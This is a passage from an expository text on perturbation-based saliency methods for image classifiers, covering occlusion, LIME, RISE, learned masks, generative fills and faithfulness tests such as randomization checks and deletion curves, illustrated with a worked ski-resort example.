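A large patch may remove several features at once, while small patches can amplify noise and make the estimates unstable, according to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026). Small patches are also more likely to leave enough of an object visible for the network to recognize it. Bau adds that a circle or an irregular region would be just as legitimate as a square.

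The stride determines the resolution of the map and most of the computation it requires, since halving the stride roughly quadruples the number of forward passes. Published settings differ widely. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, compared their method with occlusion using a 64-pixel patch and a stride of 8, which takes 441 passes on a 224-pixel image. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, used a 29-pixel patch and a stride of 3, which takes 4,356 passes on an image of the same size. Pathology images are so large that the computation required restricts occlusion to selected tiles.

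The log-odds, log P − log(1 − P), are a useful compromise between the class score and the probability because they reflect the rival classes without saturating. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) used them in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*. The ski example has only two classes, so the log-odds equal the difference between the two scores. They fall from 6 to 2 when the lower left is covered, so the drop is again 4.

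The fill used to cover a region defines what counts as its absence. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes this point about the reference image in a related gradient method, and notes that black pixels are features in image models too. If the analyst covers a black cat with a black patch, the image hardly changes, so the test can miss the cat even if it was important to the classification.

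Blurring a region avoids sharp edges but leaves colours and coarse shapes in place. Petsiuk and colleagues observe that a good classifier can often compensate for a small blurred region by using its surroundings and the remaining low-frequency information. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with maps of defects on silicon wafers, where blurred neighbours may leave enough of the defect to keep the classifier's confidence high.

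Agarwal and Nguyen measured how much evidence each fill leaves behind. They took 1,000 photographs of birds, replaced the pixels of the bird, and recorded how often an Inception-v3 network still named the right class:

| Fill for the bird | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| None (original photograph) | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Generated background | 8.9% |
| Noise | 4.4% |

Blurring was clearly the least effective way to erase a region. In a separate test on 2,000 images, the correct class still had an average probability of 0.32 after the entire image was blurred. The order of the other fills is harder to interpret. Noise may have the lowest figure because it disrupts the network's processing of the rest of the photograph, and the 8.9% for generated backgrounds may partly come from surroundings typical of certain birds.

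Two careful analysts can therefore obtain different occlusion maps for the same prediction. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which examines flood detection in radar images, treats this as part of a wider disagreement problem between methods and between settings of one method. Anyone who publishes an occlusion map should state the patch size, stride, fill and the output they measured.

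### Covering several regions at once

Shapley values, which come from game theory, deal with redundant and joint evidence by considering every combination of regions. Starting from a fully covered image, we can uncover the regions one by one in any order. A region's Shapley value is the change in the output when that region is uncovered, averaged over all possible orders. The values of all regions add up to the difference between the outputs for the full image and the fully covered one.

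The four quarters of the ski photograph have 16 combinations. The Shapley values for the probability are 0.437 for the lower left, 0.380 for the lower right, 0.135 for the upper left and −0.074 for the upper right. Covering the lower left alone had given just 0.117. With 50 regions there would be about 10¹⁵ combinations, so practical methods have to sample them.

The best-known of these is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It imitates the classifier near one image with a linear function that people can read:

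1. Divide the image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels.
2. Produce many copies of the image, each with a random selection of superpixels in grey. Describe each copy by a list z′ that contains 1 for every visible superpixel and 0 for every grey one.
3. Run the classifier on each copy z and record the class probability f(z).
4. Give each copy a weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original image x and σ sets how fast the weight declines.
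5. Find the linear function g(z′) = w·z′ that minimizes Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z′)]² while using no more than K superpixels. Lasso, a regression technique that sets many weights to zero, selects the superpixels, and ordinary least squares then determines their weights.

Each weight in w is the estimated contribution of one superpixel. Agarwal and Nguyen report common settings of 50 superpixels and 1,000 copies. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed about ten minutes to explain one prediction of an Inception network.

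With the four quarters of the ski photograph as superpixels, LIME fitted to the class score returns weights of exactly 1.5, −1, 4 and 3.5, because the score is already a linear function of the quarters. The probability is not a linear function of them, so weights fitted to it depend on which altered copies the fit weights most heavily. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that no faithful linear explanation may exist when a classifier is highly nonlinear even near the image. They suggest measuring the error of the fit and showing it to the user, which is good advice for any LIME map.

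LIME is also limited to marking the regions it starts with. A classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro" relies on a property of the whole image, which no set of superpixels can express. *LIMEcraft* (2021) reports that segmentation can produce poor superpixels when an object is partly hidden or the image is noisy, and its method lets users draw them by hand. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) studies segmentation for scanned documents, whose text and layout differ greatly from the objects in natural photographs.

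RISE, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues, does without superpixels and a linear model. It defines the importance of a pixel λ as the expected output over random masks M, given that the mask keeps this pixel:

S(λ) = E[f(I ⊙ M) | M(λ) = 1].

Here I is the image, and ⊙ multiplies each pixel by its mask value. The condition can be written as a division by the probability of keeping the pixel, so an average over N sampled masks gives an estimate:

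S(λ) ≈ 1/(N · E[M]) · Σᵢ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) Mᵢ(λ).

The map is a weighted sum of the masks, where each mask's weight is the probability the classifier assigns to the class when the image contains only the pixels that mask keeps.

Petsiuk and colleagues make each mask from a grid of 7 by 7 cells, setting each cell to 1 or 0 with equal probability. They enlarge the grid to 256 by 256 pixels with smooth transitions between cells, then cut out a 224 by 224 window at a random position so that the cell boundaries fall in different places each time. Masking single pixels independently would be a poor choice because scattered changes can have adversarial effects on the network and the number of possible masks would be enormous. They used 4,000 masks for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50, compared with 625 passes for the sliding patch. Some maps were still noisy, especially for images with objects of different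 sizes.

Averaging over all 16 combinations of the ski photograph gives the following RISE values for the probability, next to those of the other methods:

| Quarter | Covering it alone | Shapley value | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 0.009 | 0.135 | 0.786 |
| Upper right | −0.002 | −0.074 | 0.672 |
| Lower left | 0.117 | 0.437 | 0.936 |
| Lower right | 0.073 | 0.380 | 0.907 |

The three methods rank the quarters in the same order. However, RISE gives a high positive value even to the upper right, which contains evidence against the class. Keeping the upper right lowers the output, but readers can see this only by comparing its RISE value with 0.718, the average probability over all combinations.

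RISE can also explain a class that the network should not have predicted. ResNet-50 gave some probability to "cow" for a photograph of sheep, and the map for "cow" marked the one black sheep. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the training data may contain few black sheep, but they did not test this.

None of these maps shows which regions work together. To measure this, Novello and colleagues cover random sets of patches and use HSIC, a measure of statistical dependence, to calculate how strongly the output depends on whether a patch is visible. For a pair of patches, they take the output's dependence on both and subtract its dependence on each alone. With a suitable choice of the functions inside HSIC, the remainder is the interaction between the two. They report that their method is about as faithful as the best earlier black-box methods and runs up to eight times faster.

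### Learning a mask by optimization

Random masks spend many forward passes on uninformative combinations. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, search for one good mask instead. Their mask m gives every pixel a value between 1, which leaves it unchanged, and 0, which replaces it with the fill. In what they call the deletion game, the aim is to alter as little of the image as possible while making the class probability collapse:

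minimize λ‖1 − m‖₁ + f(Φ(x; m)).

The first term adds up the altered area, f is the class probability, and Φ(x; m) is the altered image. The number λ sets the price of altering more pixels. The preservation game reverses the task and looks for the smallest part of the image that keeps the probability high:

minimize λ‖m‖₁ − f(Φ(x; m)).

Fong and Vedaldi solve both by gradient descent, in 300 steps for each image. Their method therefore requires gradients, unlike LIME and RISE.

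Because the optimization searches for the lowest probability, it tends to find unnatural patterns that neural networks respond to strangely. For a photograph of a cup, the mask added fine swirls along the rim. In another photograph, it put sharp artifacts into the sky and left the pole, the object being classified, untouched. The probability fell in both cases, but the masks showed how to fool the network and revealed little about the evidence it normally uses.

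Fong and Vedaldi make such solutions harder to reach. They optimize a coarse mask of 28 by 28 values, enlarge it and smooth it. A penalty on differences between neighbouring values (total variation) discourages intricate shapes. They also shift the image by up to three pixels at random during the search, because a pattern that fools the network at one exact position often fails at the next. The full objective is:

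minimize λ₁‖1 − m‖₁ + λ₂ Σ‖∇m(u)‖^β + E[f(Φ(x shifted by τ; m))].

The second term is the smoothness penalty, where β controls how strongly abrupt changes are penalized, and the third is an average over the random shifts τ. Finally, they use blur as the fill because grey and noise create the sharp contrasts that artifacts depend on. The drawback, as described above, is that blur removes less of the evidence.

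An analyst can check a learned mask by hand. For a photograph with the label "chocolate sauce", the mask covered a spoon, although the picture also contained a jar full of sauce. Fong and Vedaldi then blurred each object separately and found that the spoon mattered more. The training photographs they examined for this class seemed to contain more spoons than jars. In another case, a different saliency method had highlighted the rear bumper of a truck. Blurring the bumper raised the probability of the truck class from 0.717 to 0.850, so the bumper was not supporting the label.

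They also used the masks to test whether animals' eyes generally matter more to the classifier than their feet. They compared the mask values at the eyes and the feet in 3,558 photographs from 76 classes of animals. In every class, the eyes were more important on average.

The trade-off between the terms remains a difficulty, because area, smoothness and probability have no common unit. Different values of λ produce different masks, with no obvious way to choose between them. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, removed this choice by fixing the area in advance. For each area a, given as a fraction of the image, they look for the smooth mask that preserves the highest class score:

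m(a) = the mask of area a that maximizes f(Φ(x; m)).

They then take the smallest area whose score reaches a chosen threshold, usually the score of the original image, and call the result an extremal perturbation. To enforce the area, they sort the mask's values and penalize their distance from a list that has the required number of ones and is otherwise zeros. To keep the mask smooth, they spread each value to neighbouring pixels, with a strength that declines with distance, and take approximately the maximum at each pixel. Ordinary smoothing would average the values and turn clear-cut values into intermediate ones.

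In the ski example, the best quarter of the photograph scores 4 and the best half scores 7.5. The best three quarters score 9, more than the whole photograph's 8, because they leave out the water. With a threshold of 8, the extremal area is therefore 75%. Fong and colleagues likewise found that about 15% of a real photograph of a porcupine scored higher than the whole image.

They also tested whether a larger preserved area gives a higher score, and it did for 98.45% of the ImageNet validation images. The test covered only areas smaller than the extremal one, so the decline from 9 to 8 in the ski photograph would not count as an exception.

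By definition, no smaller region can reach the threshold. In practice, this is true only of the smooth masks and areas that the search considered, and gradient descent may miss the best mask. The search also takes a lot of computation, with 1,600 optimization steps for each of six areas.

### Necessary and sufficient evidence

The deletion and preservation games can mark different regions of the same image without either result being wrong. Chang and colleagues, following Dabkowski and Gal, treat the two tasks separately. The smallest deletion region is the smallest part of the image whose removal destroys the prediction, while the smallest supporting region is the smallest part that is enough to produce it.

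In the ski photograph, the label changes once the score falls below 2. Keeping only the lower left quarter gives a score of 4, and keeping only the lower right gives 3.5, so either quarter is sufficient as a supporting region. Neither is necessary, because removing only one does not change the label. Both must be removed to change it, so the smallest deletion region is the entire lower half. A user who sees only the supporting region may wrongly conclude that the classifier ignored the other quarter. DD-CAM, which keeps a minimal set of units, has the same limitation.

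A test of sufficiency shows whether a logo alone could trigger the label "ski resort", while deleting the logo shows whether the network would still recognize the resort without it. Fong and colleagues also describe a hybrid, which maximizes the difference between the score inside the mask and the score outside it.

Chang and colleagues found more artifacts in deletion maps than in preservation maps. They reason that a deletion mask can succeed in many ways, because raising the probability of any of the 999 other ImageNet classes is enough. A preservation mask has to raise the probability of one particular class, which is much harder to do by accident. They therefore used the preservation task for most of their experiments.

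### Altered images that resemble no training photograph

All these tests rely on the assumption that the output changes because evidence has been removed. But a photograph with a grey square in it is unlike anything in the training data, so the network's response may have little to do with the hidden pixels. Researchers call this the out-of-distribution problem.

Agarwal and Nguyen describe a network that assigned a photograph of a freight car a probability of 0.832 for the correct class. Covering part of the car with a grey square reduced this to 0.391. In a LIME sample that left the car visible but covered much of the background with irregular grey shapes, the probability fell to 0.003. This larger drop probably occurred because the grey shapes themselves disrupted the classification, not because the background mattered more than the car.

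Random masks show that this is a wider problem. In *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025) deleted randomly chosen pixels, blurred them or replaced them with the mean colour. In their examples, the predictions of both a ResNet and a vision transformer changed, even though most of the content was still recognizable. As a control, an analyst can alter random regions of equal area and check that altering the region in question has a larger effect.

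The fill can also introduce evidence for another class, as in the example of the grey patch that excites the snow unit. Petsiuk and colleagues mention that a classifier may mistake an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background for a balloon. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) tested a ResNet50V2 on images consisting entirely of a common fill, and the network predicted a class with high probability for some of them.

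*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) examined how blacking out parts of an image affects a classifier. The black pixels shifted its predictions towards unrelated classes and impaired its use of the parts that remained visible. The resulting LIME explanations were inconsistent, and the researchers could not distinguish them from random ones. For vision transformers, they propose dropping the tokens of the hidden patches, which removes the need for a fill. This reduced the bias substantially. A standard convolutional network cannot omit patches in this way, because it requires a value for every pixel.

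### Fills from a generative model

The main alternative is to replace the region with content that could plausibly have been there. Chang and colleagues start from a precise definition. The output without region r should be the average over everything the region might have contained, given the rest of the image:

P(c | rest) = E[P(c | rest, fill)], with fills drawn from p(fill | rest).

Nobody knows this distribution for natural photographs, so the FIDO method approximates it with an inpainter, a generative network that fills in missing parts of images. FIDO learns the probability of keeping each pixel. In every step, it draws random masks from these probabilities, fills the masked areas with the inpainter and adjusts the probabilities according to the classifier's output. One image takes about a minute on a graphics processor. On 1,971 ImageNet photographs, the maps made with the strongest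 inpainter had the smallest share outside the box around the object. This is only indirect evidence of fewer artifacts, since the background may contain information that is useful for classification.

Agarwal and Nguyen added an inpainter to the sliding patch, LIME and a simplified version of Fong and Vedaldi's learned mask. They report that the maps were about as accurate as before or more accurate on three common benchmarks, and less sensitive to settings such as patch size. Their inpainter took 0.2 seconds per image, so the 4,356 positions of their sliding patch take almost 15 minutes.

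Agarwal and Nguyen disagree with Chang and colleagues about which task to use. In the preservation game, the inpainter sees only the object and has to invent the background, which it had not learned to do. In tests on photographs of birds, it filled the background with feathers and beaks. Agarwal and Nguyen therefore prefer deletion, where the inpainter replaces the object with a continuation of the background, although deletion is also more prone to artifacts. Better generators may reduce the difficulty, but the two tasks are still used to test different things.

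In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) replace LIME's fixed colours with photorealistic inpainting and report better explanations. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) applies the approach to ecology and cites medical studies that remove tumours from scans or replace lesions with healthy tissue.

Cohen and colleagues prompt Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text, to insert the classifier's second most probable class. They count a success only if the prediction changes to that class, which rules out changes to unrelated classes that an unnatural fill might cause. But this is also a different test, because it removes one kind of evidence and adds another.

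A realistic fill may restore the evidence that was removed. When Agarwal and Nguyen's sliding patch hid part of the freight car, the inpainter completed the car, and the probability fell less than with a grey fill. In the ski photograph, an inpainter would probably extend the snow from the lower right into the lower left. If the new snow raises the unit's activation to 4 again, the drop is zero, even though the lower-left quarter contributes half of the class score.

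Zero is the right answer if the question is how much the hidden pixels added to what the rest of the image already implied, but it is clearly wrong if the question is which pixels the network used to calculate its score. Grey patches come closer to answering the second question, but they make the image look unnatural.

The generator can fail in other ways too. Cohen and colleagues replaced at most half of each image, because the model often filled larger gaps with another object of the requested class. They used patches of 16 pixels because the model struggled with scattered single pixels. They also left out classes it could not draw, a common problem with fine-grained ones. *Back to the Baseline* raises the more general concern that a diffusion model's influence is difficult to separate from the classifier's. A map made with generated fills depends on both trained networks, so a different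 generator may change the map even if the classifier stays the same.

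## Checking whether a saliency map reflects the model

A saliency map can look convincing and still be wrong about the network. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that a classifier might recognize cows by the grass or cars by the road. If it relies on the grass, a correct map marks the grass, and a map that marks the cow is wrong, even though most people would prefer it. A map can therefore do well on localization (how closely it agrees with where people have marked the object) and badly on faithfulness (how closely it matches what the model's output depends on), or the reverse.

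### Agreement with the marked object

The pointing game tests localization. It counts a hit if the highest point of a map lies inside the box that people drew around an object of the class. The score is the share of hits, averaged over all classes. With a ResNet-50 on PASCAL VOC 2007, CAM scored 90.6% and RISE 88.9%. On MS COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, CAM scored 58.4% and RISE 55.6%.

Petsiuk and colleagues, who reported these results, warn that good pointing accuracy may not correlate with the causal processes in a network. If a classifier used the road to recognize a car, a map that correctly marked the road would count as a miss. The test is also easy to pass when the object fills most of the picture. For a scene label such as "ski resort", the box would be the entire photograph, and every map would score a hit.

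Researchers still conclude that a map is faithful because it looks well placed. Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *AgroVisNet*, present a small network that diagnoses diseases of radish, potato and pointed gourd with 99.52% accuracy. They take Grad-CAM maps as evidence that its predictions rest on the diseased parts of the leaf and not on the background. They may well be right, but a method that marked the most conspicuous structure in each photograph would produce similar maps. Mandal and colleagues note that earlier studies showed selected heatmaps without measuring their agreement with expert annotations. Measuring that agreement would be an improvement, but it would only test localization. Covering the lesions and measuring the change in the output would test whether the network relies on them.

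### Replacing the learned weights with random ones

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a minimum requirement for faithfulness. If a map depends on what the network has learned, it should change when someone destroys that learning. Their main test has four steps:

1. Make a saliency map with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers and make the map again.
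3. Continue layer by layer towards the input, until the whole network is random.
4. Compare each new map with the original.

They also randomized one layer at a time and left the others intact, with similar results. They tested an Inception v3 trained on ImageNet, which they randomized in 17 stages, and smaller networks for handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing (Fashion-MNIST).

One of their measures of similarity was Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the positions within each map by importance and compares the two rankings. It is 1 for the same order, −1 for the reverse order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Another was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast. When they compared gradient maps with pure noise, every measure was within 0.002 of zero.

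Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed as the weights became random. Guided backpropagation failed the test because its maps stayed the same no matter how many layers were random. This method computes the gradient but discards negative values at every ReLU on the way back through the network, which gives sharp, attractive pictures. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map to add fine detail, also failed. For example, in a network that estimates children's age from bone X-rays, the guided backpropagation map from the trained network was virtually indistinguishable from the map produced with completely random weights.

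Adebayo and colleagues compare the failing methods to edge detectors, which outline the objects in an image without any training. They explain the resemblance with a tiny network that has one 3×3 filter, followed by a ReLU and a sum over all positions. The gradient at a pixel then depends only on which of the nine positions around it are active. This pattern stays the same across uniform areas of the image and changes at edges, and the gradient changes with it, so even a random filter produces outlines. The researchers suggest only tentatively that the same principle holds for deep networks.

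Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one and multiplies the sum by the difference between the two images. Because the product contains the image itself, the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomization. However, the signs of the values became unrelated to the original ones almost immediately, and the rank correlation fell to zero. Many heatmaps hide this change because they show only absolute values.

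Grad-CAM also passed the test less clearly than the researchers' summary suggests. Measured by SSIM, its maps stayed about as similar to the originals as guided backpropagation's did. This may be because a Grad-CAM map is a small grid enlarged to the size of the photograph, so two different maps can still share much of their smooth local structure. The test therefore needs more than one measure, along with a visual check of the maps.

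In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorized more than 95% of the wrong labels but did no better than chance on new images. The gradient maps changed substantially, and Grad-CAM's became more disconnected. Guided backpropagation still gave positive values to most of the digit, so its map looked plausible even though the network had learned nothing about digits in general. This test requires training a second network, so it takes much more computation than the first.

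### Objections to the randomization test

The ski network shows how the test can mislead. Suppose the random weights for snow, tree and water are −0.5, 1 and 0.5 instead of 1, 0.5 and −1. The class activation map changes from 1.5, −1, 4 and 3.5 to 3, 0.5, −2 and −0.5, and its rank correlation with the original is −0.8. But if the random weights are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the map is 1.2, 1.1, 2 and 1.9, which ranks the four quarters in the same order as the original map.

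CAM uses the correct formula both times, but it appears to fail with the second set of weights. The feature maps have not changed, and they are strongest in the lower half of the photograph. A real network has hundreds of units and about as many negative random weights as positive ones, so an identical ranking is unlikely. The saliency maps should still be somewhat similar when only the upper layers are random, because the units below still respond to the same places. Binder and colleagues have also objected to randomizing a network from the top for this reason.

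Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images can also distort the result. An MNIST picture shows one digit on an empty background. A random network responds to the digit because the picture contains nothing else, and a correct map of the trained network should also mark the digit. The two maps can therefore agree even if the method works properly. They suspect a similar effect in ImageNet, where many photographs show a single object in the centre.

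They built tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of the picture. One task joined two small photographs, the first from a group of five classes that included "espresso" and the second from another five that included "baboon". The label depended only on the first photograph. A ResNet-18 fine-tuned on these pairs was about 77% accurate. In the examples they show, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient marked both photographs when the network was random and only the relevant one after training. In another task, the network had to recognize whether the bottom half of a digit was missing, and the guided backpropagation maps for the trained network again differed clearly from those for a random one.

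Unlike most tasks, these are designed so that the part of the image a network should use is known in advance. The photograph from the second group gives no information about the label, so a network that has learned the task well should not rely on it. A network that is wrong 23% of the time might still be influenced by it in some images, so it is not completely certain which part the network used.

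The experiments show that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned, but they are not enough to recommend it. The evidence is mostly example maps, and the bone X-rays remain a problem. If a trained and an untrained network produce the same map, an analyst cannot use it to find out what the training added.

Passing the test proves much less than failing it does. A program that ignored the network and drew random noise every time would pass, since its maps would never resemble each other. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which presents a transformer with built-in saliency maps, reports low similarity after randomization and infers that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". That inference goes too far, because low similarity shows at most that the maps depend on the weights, and such maps could still mark the wrong region.

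### Deletion and insertion curves

According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM perform very well on other measures of quality even though they fail the randomization test. The most common of these other measures remove pixels in the order of the map. Petsiuk and colleagues define the deletion test as follows:

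1. Rank all pixels by their importance in the map.
2. Set the most important ones to zero and record the class probability.
3. Continue with the next most important ones until the image is empty.
4. Plot the probability against the fraction of pixels removed and calculate the area under the curve.

In the deletion test, if the map is faithful, the probability drops early and the area under the probability curve is small. The insertion test starts from an empty or heavily blurred image and restores the most important pixels first, so a faithful map gives a fast rise and a large area.

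For the ski photograph, the class activation map ranks the quarters in the order lower left, lower right, upper left and upper right. Deleting them in this order and in the reverse order gives these probabilities for "ski resort":

| Quarters removed | Order of the map | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 0.182 | 0.996 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.881 |
| 4 | 0.119 | 0.119 |
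| Area under the curve | 0.42 | 0.86 |

In the first column, the probability rises at the end because the last quarter contains the water, which counts against the class. The average area over all 24 possible orders is 0.69. An area of 0.42 means little without this baseline, which an order has to beat to be better than random.

If both tests use the same fill, inserting pixels in the map's order produces the same images as deleting them in the reverse order, but in the opposite sequence. The area under the insertion curve is therefore also 0.86. On real photographs the two tests differ because they usually use different fills. Petsiuk and colleagues set deleted pixels to a constant value but inserted pixels into a blurred image, because sharp-edged pieces on a plain background can look like new objects.

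The curves depend only on how a map ranks the pixels. Ablation-CAM gave the upper right quarter a small positive value, although its true contribution is −1. The order is still correct, so the deletion area is again 0.42 and the error goes unnoticed. DD-CAM left out the trees, so it ranks the upper right quarter above the upper left, and its deletion area is 0.50.

*Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) describes a related measure that also uses the values. It is the correlation between each feature's importance and the effect of removing that feature on the output. If we cover one quarter of the ski photograph at a time, the correlation is exactly 1 for the class score and 0.90 for the probability. The map is the same in both cases, and the difference comes from saturation of the softmax.

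### Judging perturbation maps by perturbation

Petsiuk and colleagues compared four methods on ImageNet. These are their results for ResNet-50, and VGG-16 gave the same order:

| Method | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| Sliding patch | 0.142 | 0.662 |

This comparison is partly circular, because RISE and the deletion test both set parts of the image to zero and read the class probability. Score-CAM had a similar advantage in its own evaluation. But this circularity cannot fully explain the ranking. The sliding patch is also a perturbation method, and it came last. RISE also ranked first in the insertion test, which used blur instead of zeros.

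The circularity is more serious for methods that optimize a mask. An analyst could search directly for the pixel order with the smallest deletion area, and no map could score better on this measure. Such a search might find artifacts like those in Fong and Vedaldi's early masks, which would probably do very well in a deletion test although they reveal little about the evidence the network normally uses.

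Grad-CAM does not perturb the image, so comparing it with an occlusion map is less circular. Selvaraju and colleagues made this comparison on 2,510 photographs from PASCAL VOC. The rank correlation with the occlusion maps was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. They take this as evidence that Grad-CAM is the most faithful of the three.

All three values are very low. A rank correlation of 0.254 means the ranks in one map account for only about 6% of the variation in the ranks of the other. In the ski example, the correlation is 1. Part of the disagreement on real photographs may come from large background areas, where the values are all close to zero and their order is mostly noise.

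The occlusion maps may also be wrong, since they depend on the size of the patch and what fills it, and they miss effects that involve several regions together. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence for the ranking of the three methods than for the accuracy of any one map.

### ROAR and ROAD

Hooker and colleagues tried to solve the out-of-distribution problem of altered images with ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They remove the pixels that the maps rank as most important from all training and test images, then train a new network on what is left. If the new network is much less accurate, the maps must have identified important information. Several saliency methods came close to a random ranking of the pixels, according to the summary in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026).

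Retraining makes the altered images familiar to the network, but the test then no longer examines the original network. Suppose the maps for all ski photographs mark the snow, and we remove it. The new network can learn to recognize ski resorts by their trees and may be almost as accurate as the old one. ROAR would then give the maps a poor result, even though the original network relied mainly on snow. The new network can also use the shape of the removed area, such as the outline of a mountain slope, as a clue. ROAR therefore measures how much of the useful information in a dataset the maps mark, rather than how well they show what one particular network uses. It also takes a lot of computation, because every method and every fraction of removed pixels requires another round of training.

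ROAD ("remove and debias") keeps the original network instead of retraining a new one, which saves computation, and improves how removed pixels are filled in. It estimates each missing pixel from its neighbours and adds a little noise to make the gap less noticeable. But like any realistic fill, the estimate can restore some of the removed evidence, and it becomes less informative in the middle of a large gap.

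### How the settings changed the result for breast MRI scans

Poolpol and colleagues measured how much a deletion test depends on its settings. They used a vision transformer that classifies scans of single breasts as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. The dataset had 1,022 scans, 116 of them for testing. The network was only moderately accurate, at 57%.

The researchers removed patches in four ways. "Black" and "white" fills had values outside the range of intensities in the test scans. A third fill used the lowest intensity in the scan itself. Attention masking excludes the patch from the transformer's calculations instead of filling it. The table shows the deletion area for some of the methods, where lower is better. Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-SAM combine a transformer's attention weights with gradients for a class.

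| Order of removal | Black | White | Lowest intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With the black fill, the methods are nearly indistinguishable from a random order, and HiResCAM is slightly worse than random. With attention masking, every method in the table is clearly better than random. The maps were the same in both tests. The black patches presumably disturbed the network so much that their position hardly mattered.

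The most important result in Poolpol and colleagues' comparison is that a poor fill for removed patches can hide the difference between a useful map and a random one. They also conclude that the ranking of the methods depends strongly on how patches are removed, but this is overstated for the two best methods. Gradient Attention Rollout leads by 0.001 with the black fill and Grad-CAM by 0.010 with the white fill, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap both times.

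The target class also matters. With attention masking, Grad-CAM's deletion area was 0.336, much better than the 0.413 for plain attention rollout, which doesn't use the class. The researchers then averaged the Grad-CAM maps over the three classes, using absolute gradients so that positive and negative contributions would not cancel. The area rose to 0.475, which is worse than attention rollout and not far from the 0.512 for a random order. Some of Grad-CAM's advantage therefore seems to come from using the target class. But the averaged version is rather crude, so the comparison doesn't show which method follows the network's calculation better.

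The deletion area also depends on the size of the removed pieces and on the choice between the predicted and the correct class. Poolpol and colleagues mention both but did not vary them. In the ski example, removing the lower half of the photograph and then the upper half gives a deletion area of 0.37, while removing one quarter at a time gives 0.42, although the map and the network are the same. Areas from different studies are therefore comparable only if the settings match.

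### An impossibility theorem and its scope

Some saliency methods cannot reliably answer certain questions, however much their output is checked. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for all methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the values it assigns to the features of an input x always add up to f(x) − E[f(X)], the model's output for x minus its average output over a chosen baseline, such as a black image. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, the value of feature j depends only on fⱼ. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, have both properties.

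The theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the output behaves when one feature changes by up to δ in either direction. The user has two hypotheses, for example that the output rises with the feature or that it falls, and decides between them by looking only at the attribution values. Let specificity be the probability of a correct decision when the first hypothesis is true, and sensitivity the same for the second, each for the least favourable model. Then

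specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin toss reaches equality, so the user cannot be sure of doing better than one. The proof requires that the baseline include values of the feature outside the interval of width 2δ. It also requires that the class of possible models contain models that follow either hypothesis inside the interval and are piecewise linear outside it. Ordinary ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy the second condition.

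Suppose a model's only feature is the brightness of one pixel, currently 0.5, and the baseline is black, or 0. A complete method must assign the pixel the value f(0.5) − f(0), where f is the model's score. If f(0.5) is 3 and f(0) is 1, this value is 2, whether the score rises or falls near 0.5. A positive value therefore does not imply that making the pixel brighter would raise the score.

The theorem does not cover the plain gradient, LIME or SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can answer the question correctly if the change is small enough. They do not discuss class activation maps, and their theorem does not apply to them directly. The values of a CAM add up to the class score, but they belong to positions in the last feature maps, not to input pixels. The score is a linear function of these feature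 maps, and the researchers name linear models as an exception. Grad-CAM's ReLU breaks completeness, as in the ski example, where the map adds up to 9 and the score is 8. Being outside the theorem does not give either method a guarantee for the pixels. CAM divides up only the last step of the calculation and leaves everything between the image and the last feature maps unexplained.

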